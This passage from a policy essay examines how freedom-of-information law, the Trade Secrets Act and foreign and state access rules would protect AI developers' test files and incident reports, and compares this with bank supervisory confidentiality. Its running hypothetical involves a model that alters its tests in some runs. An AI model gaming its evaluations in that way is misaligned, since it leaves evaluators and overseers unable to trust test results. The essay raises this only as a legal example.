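The incident report, item (d), needs more care. The timeline, the cause and the repairs belong in a factual report that the developer would have written anyway, and the developer can show them to an evaluator or auditor without losing a privilege. If its lawyers have added an opinion on whether the customer could win damages, the developer should move that opinion to a separate document and withhold it. The developer should give the insurer the facts before the insurer sets a price. If the developer omits the incident and another customer later makes a claim over the same fault, the insurer may have grounds to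 refuse to pay.

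## Freedom-of-information laws when a government holds the material

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. An agency that holds a developer's incident report must therefore answer a request for it and give a legal ground for anything it withholds, whereas a private evaluator with the same report could ignore the request. The agency has 20 working days to respond, although contested requests can take years, and must release the records unless one of nine exemptions covers them. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency must still release any other parts it can reasonably separate.

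Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* describes well over 100 requests about AI filed in part of one year by journalists, nonprofits, lawyers and executives. The requesters wanted to know how agencies themselves use AI, but an AI developer could just as easily request a competitor's test file.

### When a document becomes an agency record

FOIA applies only to agency records. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1989, the agency must have created or obtained the document and must control it when the request arrives. A developer's incident report therefore becomes an agency record once a government tester saves a copy in its files and uses it for its work.

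Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a private evaluator's files are usually not open to freedom-of-information requests. In that case, a group of private doctors and scientists ran a long study of diabetes treatments with federal grants. The agency that funded the study had a right to see the raw data or take permanent custody of them, but did neither. When critics of the study requested the data, the Court held that data which a private organisation generates, owns and possesses are not agency records if no agency has obtained a copy, even when federal money paid for the research.

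The funding agency had also hired a second private group to check the study. This group looked at some of the raw data but did not pass them to the agency, and the Court still found no agency record. A government could therefore pay an evaluator such as METR to examine a developer's files and report only its conclusions, and the files would stay private.

There are a few exceptions. A private body can itself count as an agency if it is under the government's "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision" (quoted in Blutstein 2015, *recipient of grant from U.S. Dep't of Housing & Urban Development*). Since 2007, FOIA has also covered records that a contractor stores for an agency. And when an agency bases a binding rule on published research that it funded, a requester can make the agency obtain the data from the researchers, though not their trade secrets. An evaluator under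 contract to a developer fits none of these exceptions.

How a government agency gets access to material therefore determines what the public can request. If the agency tests a model through the developer's interface, it never holds the weights. If its staff read an incident report on a company laptop, it holds only their notes. These methods protect the material from FOIA requests as well as theft, but an agency without a copy will find it harder to defend its conclusions.

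### The text of Exemption 4

The most important exemption for companies is Exemption 4. It covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person" if the information is "privileged or confidential".

FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* notes that the act doesn't define a trade secret and that courts have used two definitions. Since 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, has used the narrower one. It covers a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a business uses to make its products and that took innovation or substantial effort to create. A training method fits this definition well, but an incident timeline doesn't, so the developer has to rely on the exemption's second category, which has three conditions.

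First, the information must be commercial or financial. Courts read these words broadly, but in 2023 the same appeals court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that a company's fear of losing business after bad publicity does not make information commercial. The case concerned whether the government could withhold the names of companies that supplied drugs for executions.

Exemption 4 also requires that the information come from a "person", which includes a company but not the federal government. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York refused to let the Federal Reserve use the exemption to withhold details of its own emergency loans, because the Federal Reserve had generated those details. By the same reasoning, if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation finds that a model alters its tests in 8% of runs, that figure is government-generated information. The Center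 could use the exemption to withhold only passages that reveal what the developer told it.

### What makes information confidential

The last condition, confidentiality, has caused the most litigation. Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* traces how the leading test changed.

| Period | Information a company had to submit | Information a company volunteered |
|---|---|---|
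| 1974–1992 | confidential if release would make it harder for the agency to get such information, or would do the company substantial competitive harm | same test |
| 1992–2019 | same test as before | confidential if the company did not customarily make it public |
| since 2019 | confidential if the company keeps it private and the agency gave some assurance of secrecy | same test |

The change in 2019 came from a dispute over food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the programme took in food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the sales figures. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures.

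The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Gorsuch cited a dictionary from the time Congress passed FOIA that defined "confidential" as private or secret and did not mention competitive harm. Information therefore counts as confidential "at least" when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

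For agencies, the Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* fills this gap with three questions. Information that the company does not keep private isn't confidential. Information that it does keep private is confidential if the agency expressly or implicitly promised secrecy. If the agency promised nothing, the information is still confidential unless the agency had indicated that it would publish it, since, as in *Monsanto*, a company that has fair warning of publication can hardly expect secrecy.

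A developer doesn't lose this protection by showing the document to an evaluator or insurer that has agreed to keep it secret, as long as the document stays closely held. On this point, the Justice Department relies on an earlier Supreme Court case about FBI informants, which held that a person can speak in confidence while knowing that a few others will hear.

The new test made little difference to voluntary AI testing, because the 1992 rule already protected almost anything a company volunteered and did not normally publish. Companies that are required to submit information gained the most. If Congress makes testing compulsory, developers will keep their current level of protection.

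### The harm test that Congress added

In 2016 Congress amended FOIA so that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits release. The amendment applies to requests made after June 2016, and the newspaper's request was older. The Media Institute's *Requirement to meet FOIA foreseeable harm standard for withholding records* (2019) describes a brief urging the Court to consider the amendment anyway. According to the brief, agencies could not reconcile the new rule with a reading of Exemption 4 that protects whatever a company chooses to keep private. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required genuine harm to the company's business, though not substantial harm.

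The 2016 amendment has since restored something close to his view. In a 2022 case about a drug company's clinical trial records, the appeals court in New York ruled that the protected interest was the company's own commercial or financial interest. The agency then had to show foreseeable harm to that interest, which it did. This standard is easier to meet than the one the Supreme Court rejected, but an agency must still explain what damage releasing a document would do. An agency can easily explain this for a failed training method, but it would have more difficulty with a list of the managers who knew about an incident.

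### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act, which Monsanto had invoked, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, or certain other confidential business information, without legal authority. An employee who does so can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job.

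The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1987 that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does. An official therefore usually can't choose to release a confidential incident report, even if they think the public should see it. Government lawyers have also argued that the Act makes release "prohibited by law", so agencies can withhold the material without showing foreseeable harm. If courts fully accepted this argument, the foreseeable-harm requirement added in 2016 would have almost no effect on Exemption 4.

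The Trade Secrets Act protects against leaks less than its penalties suggest. Prosecutions are rare, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under it. The Act also does nothing to stop hackers. For a developer worried about careless officials, limiting how many of them can open the file matters more than the Act's penalties.

### Notice and suits to block release

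Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering the release of possibly confidential business information must normally notify the company that supplied it. The company can then object in writing. If the agency decides to release the record anyway, it must explain why and give the company several days' notice, so that the company has time to sue to block the release. *Chrysler* established that a company can bring such a suit, known as a reverse-FOIA suit, under the general law on unlawful agency action.

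According to *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* (Castellano, 2022), when a requester sues, the judge decides afresh whether Exemption 4 applies, and the agency has to prove that it does. When a company sues to prevent release, the judge usually considers only whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had. A developer therefore needs to put its best evidence in its first objection, because it may not be able to add more in court.

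The agency also decides how far to contest disclosure. The Department of Agriculture chose not to appeal after losing the trial over the food-stamp figures, and a grocers' trade association had to intervene to continue the case. A large AI developer can afford to do this, but a small one may not be able to. But delay usually favours secrecy. The first ruling in that case came in 2012 and the last in 2019, and an unreleased AI model would be obsolete long before such a dispute ended.

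### Britain, the European Union and the states

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The act has two main exemptions for a developer's material. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests, but the department must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such balancing test. Section 41 of the British act covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would give that person grounds to sue for breach of confidence. This exemption is absolute, meaning that the act doesn't require a public-interest test, although the law of confidence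 has its own defence for disclosures in the public interest.

A clear confidentiality agreement therefore matters even more in Britain than in the United States, because it strengthens the developer's claim under section 41. Section 41 doesn't cover the institute's own test results, for much the same reason that Exemption 4 doesn't cover the Center's. For those results, the institute could cite section 43, the national security exemption, or the absolute exemption for information from the intelligence services. The British act also covers information that another body holds on an authority's behalf. If the institute hired an evaluator and had a right to its working papers, those papers could be open to requests, unlike the diabetes data in *Forsham*.

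A 2001 European Union regulation on public access to documents covers documents that EU institutions receive as well as those they write. It requires the European Commission's AI Office to refuse access if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's AI Act separately requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain under the Act.

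In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the medicines regulator to release a clinical study report with limited redactions. The court refused to presume that the whole report was confidential, as the drug company had wanted. Companies in that position have to show concretely how releasing particular passages would harm them. AI safety reports similarly mix safety evidence with commercial details, so a developer shouldn't assume that a European court would keep an entire report secret.

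State legislators have been more protective. California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of report from the state's public-records law: developers' reports of critical safety incidents, the assessments of risk from internal use that they send to the Office of Emergency Services, and employees' reports of danger. The exemption covers the whole report, and the developer does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

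New York and Illinois have general public-records exemptions for business information that are narrower than the federal one. They require some injury to the company's competitive position, much like the federal test that the Supreme Court discarded. Where a state's AI law adds no special exemption, a document that the federal government can withhold could be easier to obtain from the state. A developer that sends the same file to several governments has to consider whichever law protects it least.

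### Fear of release and the secret testing framework

Many government testers depend on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that if a national institute mishandles information or shares it too widely, companies may stop volunteering details that the institute may not know to ask for. Sharing test results with foreign institutes before a model's release adds to the risk, since a leak could help economic and geopolitical rivals.

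In the most prominent FOIA dispute about frontier AI, Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government releases far too little, including about its own rules. The dispute concerns the White House framework for reviewing models before release, which an executive order of 2 June called for. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most capable models. The framework also provides for "trusted partners" who may use a model early.

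Officials finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies. One official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The nonprofit sued on 1 September. The first response was 132 pages with almost everything redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

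The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the nonprofit narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents anyway. On 30 October it withheld every page of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government had to provide an index of what it was withholding:

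| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| the framework, dated 31 July | 7 | national security; a secrecy rule in another statute; internal government advice |
| a draft executive order on AI security | 7 | internal government advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | national security; a secrecy rule in another statute; confidential business information |

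Only the third group involves Exemption 4. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence, and a customer list is a standard example of confidential business information. This is encouraging evidence for developers that the government will defend the confidentiality of what they submit.

The grounds for withholding the framework itself look weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that an official has properly classified, yet an official had described this document as unclassified in August. An agency can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter rules that involve its most senior officials. The exemption for internal advice protects discussions within government before a decision, but this was a finished document that officials had shown to private companies.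 The other statute, the 2015 cybersecurity act, protects threat information that companies share and does not obviously extend to the government's own procedures. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

Keeping the framework secret also makes it harder for developers to judge their own exposure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was supposed to set out requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Any assurance of privacy that a developer could later cite under Exemption 4 would be in those requirements. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while smaller and open-source companies were mostly left to guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have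 asked the White House to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies without a briefing won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

Public test results have also become scarcer. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

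Some important exchanges leave no records to request. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* notes that the meeting produced no written record or public statement. Agencies may prefer this because a document can end up in court and limit what they do later. But if a bank is attacked, nobody will be able to establish exactly what its chief executive learned at the briefing. The article recommends a confidential written summary to preserve that evidence. Developers and government testers who are tempted to deal only by telephone could do the same.

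The two complaints mostly concern different documents. Developers fear disclosure of their methods, customers and incident files, while the framework's critics want to see the government's rules for testing models. Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified benchmarks. The government could publish the testing procedure and its confidentiality terms without revealing any company's secrets, and developers would then know what protection they were getting.

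### The sample file

The unreleased weights, item (a), stay out of the agency's records if the Center runs the model on the developer's servers. If the Center did hold a copy, Exemption 4 would almost certainly cover it. The training method, item (b), is confidential business information even if a court doubts that a failed method meets the narrow definition of a trade secret. Both the developer and its customer could object to the release of the reasoning transcripts, item (c). Exemption 4 is less certain to cover transcripts that the Center generates in its own tests, because the Center didn't obtain them from anyone.

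The incident report, item (d), is a better test of the law. Suppose the developer signs a voluntary agreement in which the Center promises to keep the developer's documents secret. The developer then sends the Center a copy of the report marked "confidential". The report is now an agency record, and a journalist who hears about the cheating requests it.

The Center notifies the developer, which has to justify its objection passage by passage. The developer keeps such reports private and has a written promise of confidentiality, so the answers to the Justice Department's first two questions are yes. Its objections should succeed for the description of the scoring rule, the customer's name and the delay to the launch, because these are plainly commercial and their release would help competitors. FOIA's separate exemption for personal privacy would probably protect the names of junior staff.

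The developer has a weaker case for withholding the rest. A judge might call a sentence such as "staff noticed the altered tests in March and told two managers" commercial, because it describes how a company handled a fault in its product. But a judge who followed the 2023 decision on execution drugs might not, if the company's main concern was its reputation, and the Center would then have to release the sentence. The most likely result is a heavily redacted report, perhaps with a bare timeline, and the journalist may have to sue to get even that.

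The developer could reduce the risk further by showing the report to the Center's staff on a company laptop, or by sending a version without the customer's name or the method. It can do little to protect the Center's own written findings, which may describe the same incident and which Exemption 4 covers only in part. Other exemptions might protect drafts and classified passages, but FOIA has no exemption for AI testing comparable to Exemption 8, which protects bank examination records.

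FOIA's exemptions also do not apply to Congress. A committee can demand the complete report and may publish it, whatever the Center promised.

Public records requests pose little remaining risk to technical secrets that a developer volunteers to an American agency. The risk is larger for unflattering facts with little commercial value, for findings the government produces itself, and for copies held in Europe or in states that require proof of competitive harm. A developer can reasonably insist on a written promise of secrecy before sending anything. These risks do not justify withholding the report from a private evaluator, whose files the public usually has no right to request.

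## Confidential supervisory information in bank supervision

Exemption 8 is part of a wider system that lets American bank supervisors read almost anything inside a bank, record their assessments, and keep those assessments from the public. The system depends on a category called confidential supervisory information (CSI), which is information produced by or for a supervisor's examinations. The supervisor controls who sees CSI, even when it is in the bank's own files. A bank therefore can't publish its examination report or quote favorable passages from it to investors.

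Four federal agencies run this system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, and the state-chartered banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks how larger banks treat consumers. A large banking group answers to several of these agencies, each with its own confidentiality rules.

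### Examinations and ratings

Bank supervisors can examine a bank without its permission. By statute, an OCC examiner may thoroughly examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Full examinations normally take place every 12 months, but smaller, healthy banks qualify for an 18-month cycle. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports that nearly 200 more banks may move to the longer cycle under a rule the agencies issued in September 2026. The largest banks have teams of examiners year-round.

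An examination ends with a report to the bank's board that describes the bank's condition, lists the problems management must fix, and gives a CAMELS rating. CAMELS stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1, the best, to 5, and give an overall score on the same scale. A poor score can block a merger or raise the bank's deposit insurance premium. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* describes banks' attempts in August 2026 to limit downgrades and perhaps abolish the management score.

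The content of the reports is also changing. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026).

### What counts as CSI

The Federal Reserve has the most detailed definition in force. Its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR) define confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that is protected by Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. CSI includes anything the Federal Reserve creates or obtains for its supervision, investigations or enforcement, and anything derived from or related to that material. Standard examples are examination reports, ratings and letters from supervisors.

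The definition also covers passages in other documents that would reveal the information. If a bank's directors discuss an examination report at a board meeting, only the passages in the minutes that would reveal the report's contents are confidential supervisory information, even though the bank's own secretary wrote them.

A bank can share its ordinary business records with whomever it likes, even after giving copies to an examiner. If an examiner gets a copy of a bank's business plan, for example, that copy is confidential supervisory information (CSI), but the bank's own copy is not. The Federal Reserve clarified this in 2020 after banks complained that a draft of its rule could make almost any internal document CSI. The exclusion for business records doesn't cover documents that reveal what supervisors have told the bank. A memo headed "How we will answer the examiners' criticisms" is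 therefore CSI even if it never leaves the bank.

The other agencies draw the boundary differently:

| Agency | Its term | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | confidential supervisory information | information protected by Exemption 8, with anything derived from it |
| OCC | non-public OCC information | anything the OCC need not release under FOIA or has not yet published under its duty to publish enforcement orders |
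| FDIC | exempt records; "confidential information" under a 2026 proposal | FDIC information exempt from release under FOIA |
| CFPB | confidential supervisory information | examination reports, supervisory letters and information derived from them |

The law requires the agencies to publish some supervisory documents, including final enforcement orders and evaluations of how well banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. An outsider can learn that an agency formally ordered a bank to fix its risk controls, but not that examiners had privately criticised those controls for three years before the order.

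### The agency as owner

Bank supervisors claim ownership of confidential supervisory information (CSI) even when a bank holds it. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, all CSI "remains the property of the Board", and recipients may not use it for an unauthorised purpose or disclose it without permission, except as the rule allows. Under the OCC's current rule, also in the eCFR, non-public OCC information is the Comptroller's property. People who obtain it under the rule may not copy it or take it off the premises unless the OCC agrees. In an older version of the rule, reproduced by Chan Robles, an examination report "is loaned to the bank".

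A bank can't waive the confidentiality of an agency's report on it, because the information belongs to the agency. The restrictions still apply after the report is shared, so a consultant who receives it from the bank is bound by the agency's rules as well as by the consulting contract. The agency can also demand its records back.

Bank regulators, somewhat oddly, claim to own supervisory information about a bank's own business. A bank that buys a new computer system because examiners criticised the old one may tell investors about the system but not about the criticism. This can conflict with securities law, which can require companies to disclose important facts. The Federal Reserve considered the conflict when it revised its rule in 2020, but declined to let banks decide for themselves when securities law required disclosure, saying that the agencies should address the question together.

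### Keeping the reports from the public and from courts

Exemption 8 of FOIA covers material in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that a financial supervisory agency prepares or uses. Courts have read it very broadly. Unlike Exemption 4, it doesn't require the information to be commercial or to come from the bank, so it protects the supervisor's own opinions. To withhold a record, the agency must still foresee some harm from releasing it or be forbidden by law to do so, but it can usually cite the risk of alarming depositors as the harm.

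A FOIA exemption doesn't determine what an opponent can obtain in a lawsuit, so supervisors rely there on a separate doctrine called the bank examination privilege. K&L Gates lists it alongside the privileges that lawyers' clients have, and notes that other kinds of company don't benefit from it. The privilege covers supervisors' opinions and recommendations, such as an examiner's view that a bank's managers are complacent, and the bank's responses to them, but not plain facts such as the number of overdue loans.

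The bank examination privilege belongs to the agency, which has to assert it. The privilege is qualified, so a judge can override it for good reason. The judge considers how relevant the material is, whether the party seeking it could get the evidence elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future.

Someone who wants CSI for a lawsuit is supposed to apply to the agency before asking a judge. The Federal Reserve requires applicants to describe the documents narrowly, explain why no other source will do, and promise to seek a court order protecting the documents' confidentiality. It approves a request only if the applicant's need is substantial and outweighs the need for secrecy. A bank that receives a subpoena for non-public OCC information must tell the OCC at once so that the agency can object.

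These rules can't bind a court completely. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Ohio ruled on Procter & Gamble's request for supervisory documents from Bankers Trust, a bank it was suing. The court held that Congress had not empowered the Federal Reserve to make a bank disobey a discovery order. The judge could examine the documents and decide whether the privilege applied. The OCC's rule has the same limit. It permits disclosure when a federal court orders it after giving the OCC an opportunity to object.

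### Showing a supervisor privileged documents

Bank examiners often want to read a bank's confidential legal advice, such as a lawyers' memo estimating the chance of losing a lawsuit, which the bank uses to decide how much money to set aside. Showing such a memo to a government agency would ordinarily end the privilege against everyone else. But under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress passed in 2006, a person who submits information to a federal banking agency, the CFPB, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision keeps any privilege against other people.

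Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that the provision spares banks from choosing between obeying their regulator and preserving their privilege. A companion provision, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), lets the agencies share privileged material with one another without waiving the privilege. A plaintiff suing the bank therefore can't use the examination to get a privileged memo from the bank's lawyers.

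Lawyers disagree about whether a bank has to hand over the memo. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* argues that bank regulators can fully interview in-house lawyers and examine all their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite, stressing how long courts have protected communications between lawyers and their clients. Section 1828(x) covers only what happens after disclosure and doesn't itself require a bank to disclose anything. But a bank that refuses has to explain itself to the people who rate its management, and it can no longer use the easiest excuse, that disclosure would help its opponents.

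From a bank's point of view, the protection has a gap because the Federal Reserve doesn't commit to warning banks before it passes their privileged documents to other agencies under a subpoena or court order. A commenter on its draft rule asked for such a warning in 2019. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), the notice that announced the revised rule, rejects the request because the law doesn't require a warning and giving one might reveal a secret investigation. The notice advises banks to mark privileged documents clearly.

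### One report and its readers

Suppose the Federal Reserve examines Lakeside, a fictional state-chartered bank. Examiners ask for its loan files, board minutes and plans for a sudden rush of withdrawals. They conclude that the plans assume, without good evidence, that large business customers will keep their deposits there. An examiner writes this in a draft, discusses it with Lakeside's managers, and corrects a sentence that misdescribed one of the bank's models. The draft, the examiner's notes and the managers' replies are all confidential supervisory information (CSI).

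The final report goes to Lakeside's board with an instruction to fix the withdrawal plans by September. Directors and officers may read it, and Lakeside may share it with its own staff and staff at affiliated companies when this is necessary or appropriate for business purposes. The person who runs the withdrawal model clearly qualifies, but a branch manager who is just curious does not.

Lakeside's outside lawyers and auditors may also read the report if their work requires it. They had to read it on the bank's premises until 2020, when the Federal Reserve dropped that restriction. The Federal Reserve had proposed requiring special written agreements instead, but abandoned the idea after commenters pointed out that lawyers and auditors already have duties of confidentiality.

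A consultant whom Lakeside hires to rebuild the model must have a written contract and agree in writing to follow the Federal Reserve's rules and use the information only for that job. Before 2020, Lakeside would have needed permission to show the consultant the report. Now it must instead keep a log of what it discloses to such service providers, precise enough to identify the specific information, and give the log to the Federal Reserve on request. A commenter had suggested the log as a substitute for advance approval. This arrangement is sensible because the bank can start repairs immediately and the supervisor can still trace a leak.

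If the FDIC asks for Lakeside's board minutes, the bank needs approval from its contact at the Federal Reserve before sending the passages that discuss the examination. The Federal Reserve can send the examination report to the FDIC itself. A criminal statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1906*, also prohibits examiners from revealing the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans to unauthorised people.

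Lakeside needs written permission to show the report to a potential buyer, a shareholder, a rival bank with the same problem or a candidate to be its next chief executive. In 2019 a few commenters asked the Federal Reserve to let banks discuss the findings with each other when it had examined the same activity at several of them. The Federal Reserve refused in 2020, because competitors might misuse market-sensitive information and because advice that suits one bank can be wrong for another.

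Insurers are also excluded. In the early 2000s some insurers began asking banks for their CAMELS ratings before selling them cover for claims against directors and officers. The agencies responded in February 2005 with an interagency advisory reminding banks that the law forbids them to give ratings or other nonpublic supervisory information to insurers without permission. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory and Confidential Information (Treatment and Communication)* still lists the advisory among its policy letters. Insurers can use a bank's published accounts and quarterly regulatory filings, which contain far more financial detail than most companies disclose. They do not get the supervisor's judgment of the managers, which would probably interest them most.

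### The Goldman Sachs leak

The best-known breach of these rules involved Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who in 2014 joined a group at Goldman Sachs that advised banks. He obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, and used them in his work for Goldman. Some of the documents concerned a bank that Goldman was advising. Goldman dismissed Bansal and reported the leak.

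Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property. Each received probation, community service and a fine, which was $5,000 for Bansal and $2,000 for Gross. New York's Department of Financial Services, the state supervisor, fined Goldman $50 million in October 2015. The Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in August 2016, ordered it to improve its controls, and alleged that its staff had been using CSI in presentations to clients and prospective clients since at least 2012.

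The Federal Reserve's complaint against Goldman was largely about its use of confidential supervisory information, which Goldman hadn't published. This helps explain why the agency refused in 2020 to narrow its rule to unauthorised disclosure. Commenters had argued that a ban on unauthorised use was vague and would catch employees by accident. The Federal Reserve answered that it needed the ban to stop people from exploiting the information for personal gain.

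The case also shows how much enforcement depends on the supervisor's wider power over a bank. A contract claim would have required proof of a financial loss from the leak, which is hard to identify. The agencies could instead fine Goldman because they supervised it. Once the two men had left, the agencies had no comparable power over them apart from criminal charges and industry bans.

The criminal charges relied on 18 U.S.C. 641, which punishes the theft of government property. They now look less secure because courts have since questioned whether confidential government information counts as property under that law. In 2020 the Federal Reserve supported its position by citing a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in New York about leaked plans for Medicare payments, but the same court reversed itself in 2022. The OCC (2026) has proposed deleting the reference to section 641 from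 its own rule. It says the threat of prison discourages banks from making lawful disclosures, and that it would refer a leak to prosecutors only in extraordinary circumstances.

### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. That April the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The Fed also released examination letters and ratings that it normally keeps confidential.

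According to the review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had criticised its planning for withdrawals in November 2021 and, a year later, the models it used to measure the effect of rising interest rates. Similar weaknesses caused the bank to fail. Depositors, most of whom had more in their accounts than the FDIC insured, did not know about the warnings.

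Publication might not have saved the bank. Supervisors rated it satisfactory until the summer of 2022, and even then gave its liquidity a passing grade, so many depositors would have felt reassured if they had been able to read the ratings. Barr's review concluded that supervisors had failed to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and had acted too slowly on the problems they did see. A public warning in late 2021 could still have helped, because interest rates were low and the bank could have raised capital fairly cheaply. Its managers would also have had to explain to shareholders why they weren't acting.

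The main danger was already public. The bank's 2022 accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, roughly as much as its entire capital. Few depositors reacted until March. A published list of 31 findings might have drawn more attention than a note to the accounts, but it could also have started the run earlier.

The stronger lesson is that confidentiality kept outsiders from questioning the supervisors. Outsiders couldn't see that examiners had repeated their criticisms for more than a year without making the bank fix the problems. Congress and the press could judge the Federal Reserve's performance only after the bank failed, and mostly from documents the Federal Reserve chose to release.

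### Does secrecy produce candour?

Regulators and scholars disagree about whether the benefits of this secrecy outweigh its harms. Its defenders argue that it helps prevent runs, because depositors who read that examiners doubt a bank's management may withdraw their money and cause a bank that could have recovered to fail. They also argue that secrecy encourages candour. A banker is more likely to admit that a loan is going bad, and an examiner is more likely to write that the chief executive lacks the ability to run the bank, if neither expects those statements to become public. The Federal Reserve calls the preservation of candour the key purpose of the bank examination privilege.

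Critics reply that secrecy protects supervisors at least as much as banks. An agency that has ignored its own examiners' warnings, or has bullied a sound bank over trivial matters, can rely on the same rules to hide it. Shareholders can't discipline managers over criticisms they aren't allowed to read, and a bank that thinks its rating is unfair can't dispute it publicly.

The argument about runs is well supported, because banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at once. Even so, supervisors have sometimes published sensitive findings without serious harm. In May 2009, during a financial crisis, the Federal Reserve released stress-test results for 19 named large banking companies, including how much capital each one lacked, and no run followed. The government had promised capital to any that couldn't raise it privately, so this doesn't show that a weaker bank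 could survive the same publicity without help.

There is less evidence for the candour argument. It rests on supervisors' reports of their own experience, and it is hard to count the admissions that bankers would have withheld under a more open system. Examiners can also compel a bank to produce its records, so they need candour for things a file may not contain, such as a risk manager's private doubts about a model. Secrecy is most defensible for those conversations and for recent opinions about particular people, and less so for a finding that has stayed unresolved for years.

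The OCC now argues that its rules give too much weight to confidentiality, keep banks from meeting legitimate business needs efficiently, and limit the public's ability to hold the agency accountable. Yet it still warns that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and make banks and supervisors less frank with each other. Under one of its remedies, the OCC would withhold a record at least 25 years old from a FOIA requester only if an exemption applied and there was also good cause for secrecy. This would help historians, but 25 years is too long to wait for anyone hoping to correct a supervisor's current mistakes.

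People outside a supervisory team can judge its work without all of its confidential information being made public. Twice a year, the Federal Reserve publishes a report on themes from its examinations, without naming banks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can read examination reports, and its employees commit a crime if they reveal borrowers' names to unauthorised people. For many failed banks, the supervisor's inspector general must also investigate what went wrong, but that inquiry starts only after the bank has failed.

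### The proposals of 2026

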